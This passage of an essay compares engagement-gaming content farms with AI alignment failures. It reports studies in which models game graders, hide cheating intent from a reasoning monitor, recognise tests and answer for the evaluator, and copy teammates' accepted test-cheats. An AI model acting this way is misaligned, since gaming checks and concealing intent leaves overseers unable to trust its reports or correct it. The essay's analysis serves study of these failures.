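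Suppose 2 per cent of posts come from producers who know a trick that adds 5 to the measure and nothing to the benefit. Their posts fill about 98 per cent of the promoted places, and the average benefit of promoted posts falls to about 0.6. If the trick also lowers each post's benefit by 1 while still adding 5 to the measure, the average falls to about −0.4, and the platform would serve its users better by choosing posts at random.

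El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish these outcomes formally. They call the law weak when optimizing the measure further does nothing for the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. They prove that the result depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur. In the example, a gap above 5 arises by chance in fewer than one post in 3 million, but about one post in 100 has such a gap once some producers use the trick. A proxy with only small errors can survive a good deal of optimization, which qualifies the claim that every proxy fails under pressure. Producers who study the ranking cause trouble because they create the large errors.

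Payment adds another problem, which Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect. In the story behind the name, British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, Michael Smith used bots to play songs so that he could collect the royalties.

Producers can also exploit a measure without a bounty. In the model that Manheim and Garrabrant name after Campbell's law, the regulator and the agent each have a measure:

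regulator's measure = regulator's goal + X

agent's measure = agent's goal × X

If X averages zero, the agent's measure is uncorrelated with the agent's goal across all cases but positively correlated with it among the cases the regulator selects. Begging for comments in captions fits this description. It is worth nothing to a page owner on its own, but becomes valuable once the platform promotes whatever attracts comments.

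The evidence from platforms is strongest where producers can manipulate the measure directly. Most plays of AI-generated tracks on Deezer were fake, and slop websites scored better than clean ones on advertisers' checks. Engagement has held up better as a measure in social feeds. Milli and colleagues found mostly small effects of engagement ranking on Twitter, though cheap AI generation had not yet had much time to change what people posted.

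### Deception that no one chose

Selection can also spread a trait that nobody rewards. Biologists describe this with the Price equation. Ignoring changes that arise in copying, it reads

change in the average trait = covariance of success and trait ÷ average success

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simple simulated learner trained with a reward that depended only on the quality of its actions. Some actions carried a trait that did not affect the reward. The trait became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and rarer when it tended to accompany poor ones, and the Price equation closely tracked both changes. A trait that no action displayed could not spread.

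Invented figures in posts could spread the same way. Suppose 10 per cent of a model's posts contain one, and that these posts win 55 per cent of their contests while the others win 50 per cent, perhaps because a precise number sounds authoritative. If winners multiply in proportion to their wins, the share of posts with invented figures rises to 10.9 per cent after one round and about 43 per cent after 20. This could happen without anyone asking for false numbers, and readers who can't check the figures won't know to vote against them.

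The clearest case of unintended falsehood on platforms, the copied caption under the crab Jesus, is trivial. The more harmful deceptions, such as the invented doctors and Smith's false accounts, were mostly deliberate. Experiments with language models therefore support the claim better than the platform cases, particularly Wei and colleagues' finding that trained models came to accept false evidence they had invented.

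### Models that follow their grader

A model could also learn to pursue the score itself. This is hard to detect because a model that does what its developers want and one that does whatever the grader rewards behave identically as long as the developers and the grader agree. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart. The researchers trained two copies of a model, each on different invented documents about what its grader and its developer preferred. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise they had made.

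The team applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. An early version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 24 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The gap is more reliable than either rate, because the documents cover honesty and seem to have made the models more honest in general.

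*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues' o3 results are also weak evidence of how a released model behaves after safety training.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a possible explanation of why training might produce this tendency. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The paper predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which diverse enough training makes reward-seeking dominant even if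 it was very rare at the start.

The same seems to be true of producers. A creator devoted to one subject earns well only while the ranking favours it, whereas one who chooses subjects by their engagement numbers can earn under any ranking. The news channels DFRLab studied switched countries several times, and "Felmon" presented for both sides of American politics. If the prediction holds for producers, a platform that often changes its ranking weights will favour people with no attachment to what they publish.

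### Monitors in the training loop

When a designer penalizes whatever a monitor catches, the behaviour it misses survives. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) summarizes the clearest evidence on AI, which comes from OpenAI researchers. A monitor that read a coding model's written reasoning could spot cheating. When the researchers added the monitor to the training reward and optimized heavily, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention in its reasoning. Later work found similar concealment, which carried over to new tasks, after training that penalized only the model's final actions.

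A detector can appear to get worse even if no producer learns anything. Suppose there are 100 spam channels, and a detector catches 90 of them with 90 per cent probability each and the other ten with 20 per cent probability each. Its overall recall is 83 per cent. After one sweep, 17 channels remain and recall on them is 57 per cent. After a second sweep, about seven remain and recall is 29 per cent. Spam has fallen by 93 per cent, so the detector has worked well. The falling recall becomes a problem only if the surviving channels expand to replace those removed or newcomers copy them. The synthetic gap between new spam methods and countermeasures gives them time to do so.

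An AI developer can run a monitor without feeding the results into training, so that training doesn't push the model to evade it, and use what the monitor finds to correct the task or the grader. A platform that removes channels cannot keep its results from producers in the same way, because they see which channels disappear. The nearest equivalent would be to use some detectors only for measurement and never act on what they find.

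Tests can fail in the same way as monitors. Højmark and colleagues found that some models recognized the conflict between grader and user as a test and chose the user because they expected evaluators to reward that. Such a model would pass by doing what it expects to be rewarded, which is the habit the test was meant to expose.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Producers copy one another's published posts. Teams of AI agents resemble this, but training does not. Vaid studied such copying in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each session in which a model submitted work as one agent. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included one test expecting a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions told them not to write code aimed at passing particular tests, and to stop and report an impossible task. In team conditions, agents could read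 a shared record of their teammates' code, usually labeled as accepted or rejected.

The table gives results for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which most of the experiments used. The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat that the tests had accepted | 94% |
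| An accepted cheat, plus a line reversing the acceptance after an audit | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged and nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

The agents' parameters never changed, so no training took place. Vaid offers two explanations, and the results fit both. Acceptance may have acted as permission, since adding one sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted raised the number of agents that cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68. The record also showed agents a method that worked, which would explain why many copied even rejected cheats. Producers similarly learn what a platform will accept from its published payment terms. They learn methods that work from viral posts, and they still know those methods after the posts are removed.

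An honest agent's warning worked well before the system had accepted a cheat, but poorly afterwards. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. For a platform, that would mean withholding payment until it reviews the content, which would also delay income for honest creators.

The spread of cheating had limits. In networks of 256 agents that could each see six neighbours, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the difference almost vanished. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported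 the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so the experiments don't show that agents would pick up false news or fake cures as readily.

### Where the comparison fails

Producers are mostly people who write prompts to make money. A content farmer reads the payment terms and plans around them, but a trained model does not necessarily want reward in the way the farmer wants money. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward is a signal that changes a system during training and does not automatically become its goal. If it always did, the essay adds, a learning algorithm could force a person to become a drug addict. The late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied resembles the farmer, but Olmo 3 apparently does not, so the comparison may suit only some models.

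A producer who imitates a video copies only what is visible, whereas training adjusts the parameters behind a model's whole answer, including any written reasoning. Training can therefore reinforce habits that nobody would notice in the output. But a developer who finds a bad habit can go back to an earlier version of the model, while Facebook can't make its producers work as they did in 2022.

Engagement is a poor proxy for what users want but a fairly good one for what a platform earns. When a page of invented protests holds people's attention, Meta sells advertising next to it, as it did with the Sri Lankan network. By contrast, a developer whose coding model cheats on tests has a worse product and a strong reason to fix the reward. This makes the platform cases look worse than a typical alignment failure, which also harms the designer. The difference is smaller for AI companies that earn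 more when people use their chatbots longer.

Selection by deliberate choice also differs from natural selection. *The Selfish Machine* argues that an evolutionary process becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct it more, and compares AI development to domestication, with developers selecting for traits such as docility. This comparison fits a laboratory choosing between versions of a model much better than it fits a platform, where no one chooses which content farms succeed.

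### The view that this is ordinary spam

Someone who works on spam could fairly object that these cases don't need alignment theory. Charles Goodhart was writing about British monetary policy in 1975, and the cobra story is older. The aims of content farms are well known, and withheld royalties, closed channels and, in Smith's case, prison are ordinary remedies. The cases barely involve the hard part of alignment, which is working out the aims of a system whose reasoning may not be visible or truthful.

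This view is largely right about the platforms. Alignment research would not have caught Smith any sooner, and the failures at Facebook and YouTube came more from weak enforcement and commercial interest than from a lack of theory. *The sterile society* (Tan, 2026) finds the same pull towards proxies in pop culture, academia and urban design, which suggests that the problem comes from competition in general.

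The cases are more useful to AI developers than alignment theory is to platforms. They show what happens after a reward is repaired, when those being rewarded can read the changes and adapt. They also cover years of activity and billions of views, a scale no laboratory experiment can match. The objection that the makers were motivated by money applies less to Vaid's agents, which had no bank account and no stake in the outcome. An accepted cheat in a shared file was enough to get most of them to cheat. Cutting off payment, the standard remedy for spam, would have had no effect on them.

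### When agents run the channels

The best-documented operations still have people in charge, though parts of them run with little supervision. AutoBait's sites ran on ready-made prompts, and one of the news channels DFRLab studied left a chatbot's remarks in its video descriptions, which suggests that nobody read them before publication. But Caleb Chan says even his company employed writers, editors and hosts. Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, comes closer to autonomous production because agents do the posting, although its main audience is other agents.

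An agent that chose its own subjects, published, read the view counts and adjusted would repeat these steps faster than a human operator. A format that started at 1 per cent of a channel's output, and whose odds rose by 10 per cent at each review of the results, would reach half of the output after about 49 reviews. That would take eleven months for an operator who checked once a week and two days for an agent that checked every hour, provided that views arrived fast enough to learn from. Platforms that revise their rules every few months would then be responding to producers who had already adapted many times.

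Responsibility would also become harder to assign. The owner of Britain Today claimed not to know what his videos said. If an agent ran the page, that could be true. Wire fraud, the offence behind Smith's conviction, requires an intent to deceive, and an owner who had only asked for more views might not have one. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) lists ways several interacting systems can go wrong, including accidental steering and input spoofing, and argues that research on multi-agent AI had not dealt with them. Bots that feed false plays to a recommender are a simple case of spoofing. Agents that each followed a harmless instruction could accidentally steer a feed by flooding it.

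The models would also come under selection. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) treats selection pressure as a risk factor with two sources. Training shapes an individual model, while the choices of developers, consumers and regulators determine which models spread. If thousands of channels ran on a handful of models, a developer whose model refused to invent news could change every channel using it at once, which no platform rule can do.

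Vaid's results show how much the choice of model could matter, since agents built on Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in the same situation where nearly all the gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated. The models may compare differently elsewhere, because Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Channel owners would be free to choose their model, and if an honest one lost views, some would switch to one that did not refuse. The most common models on the platform would then be those that won engagement, even if no developer had trained for it.
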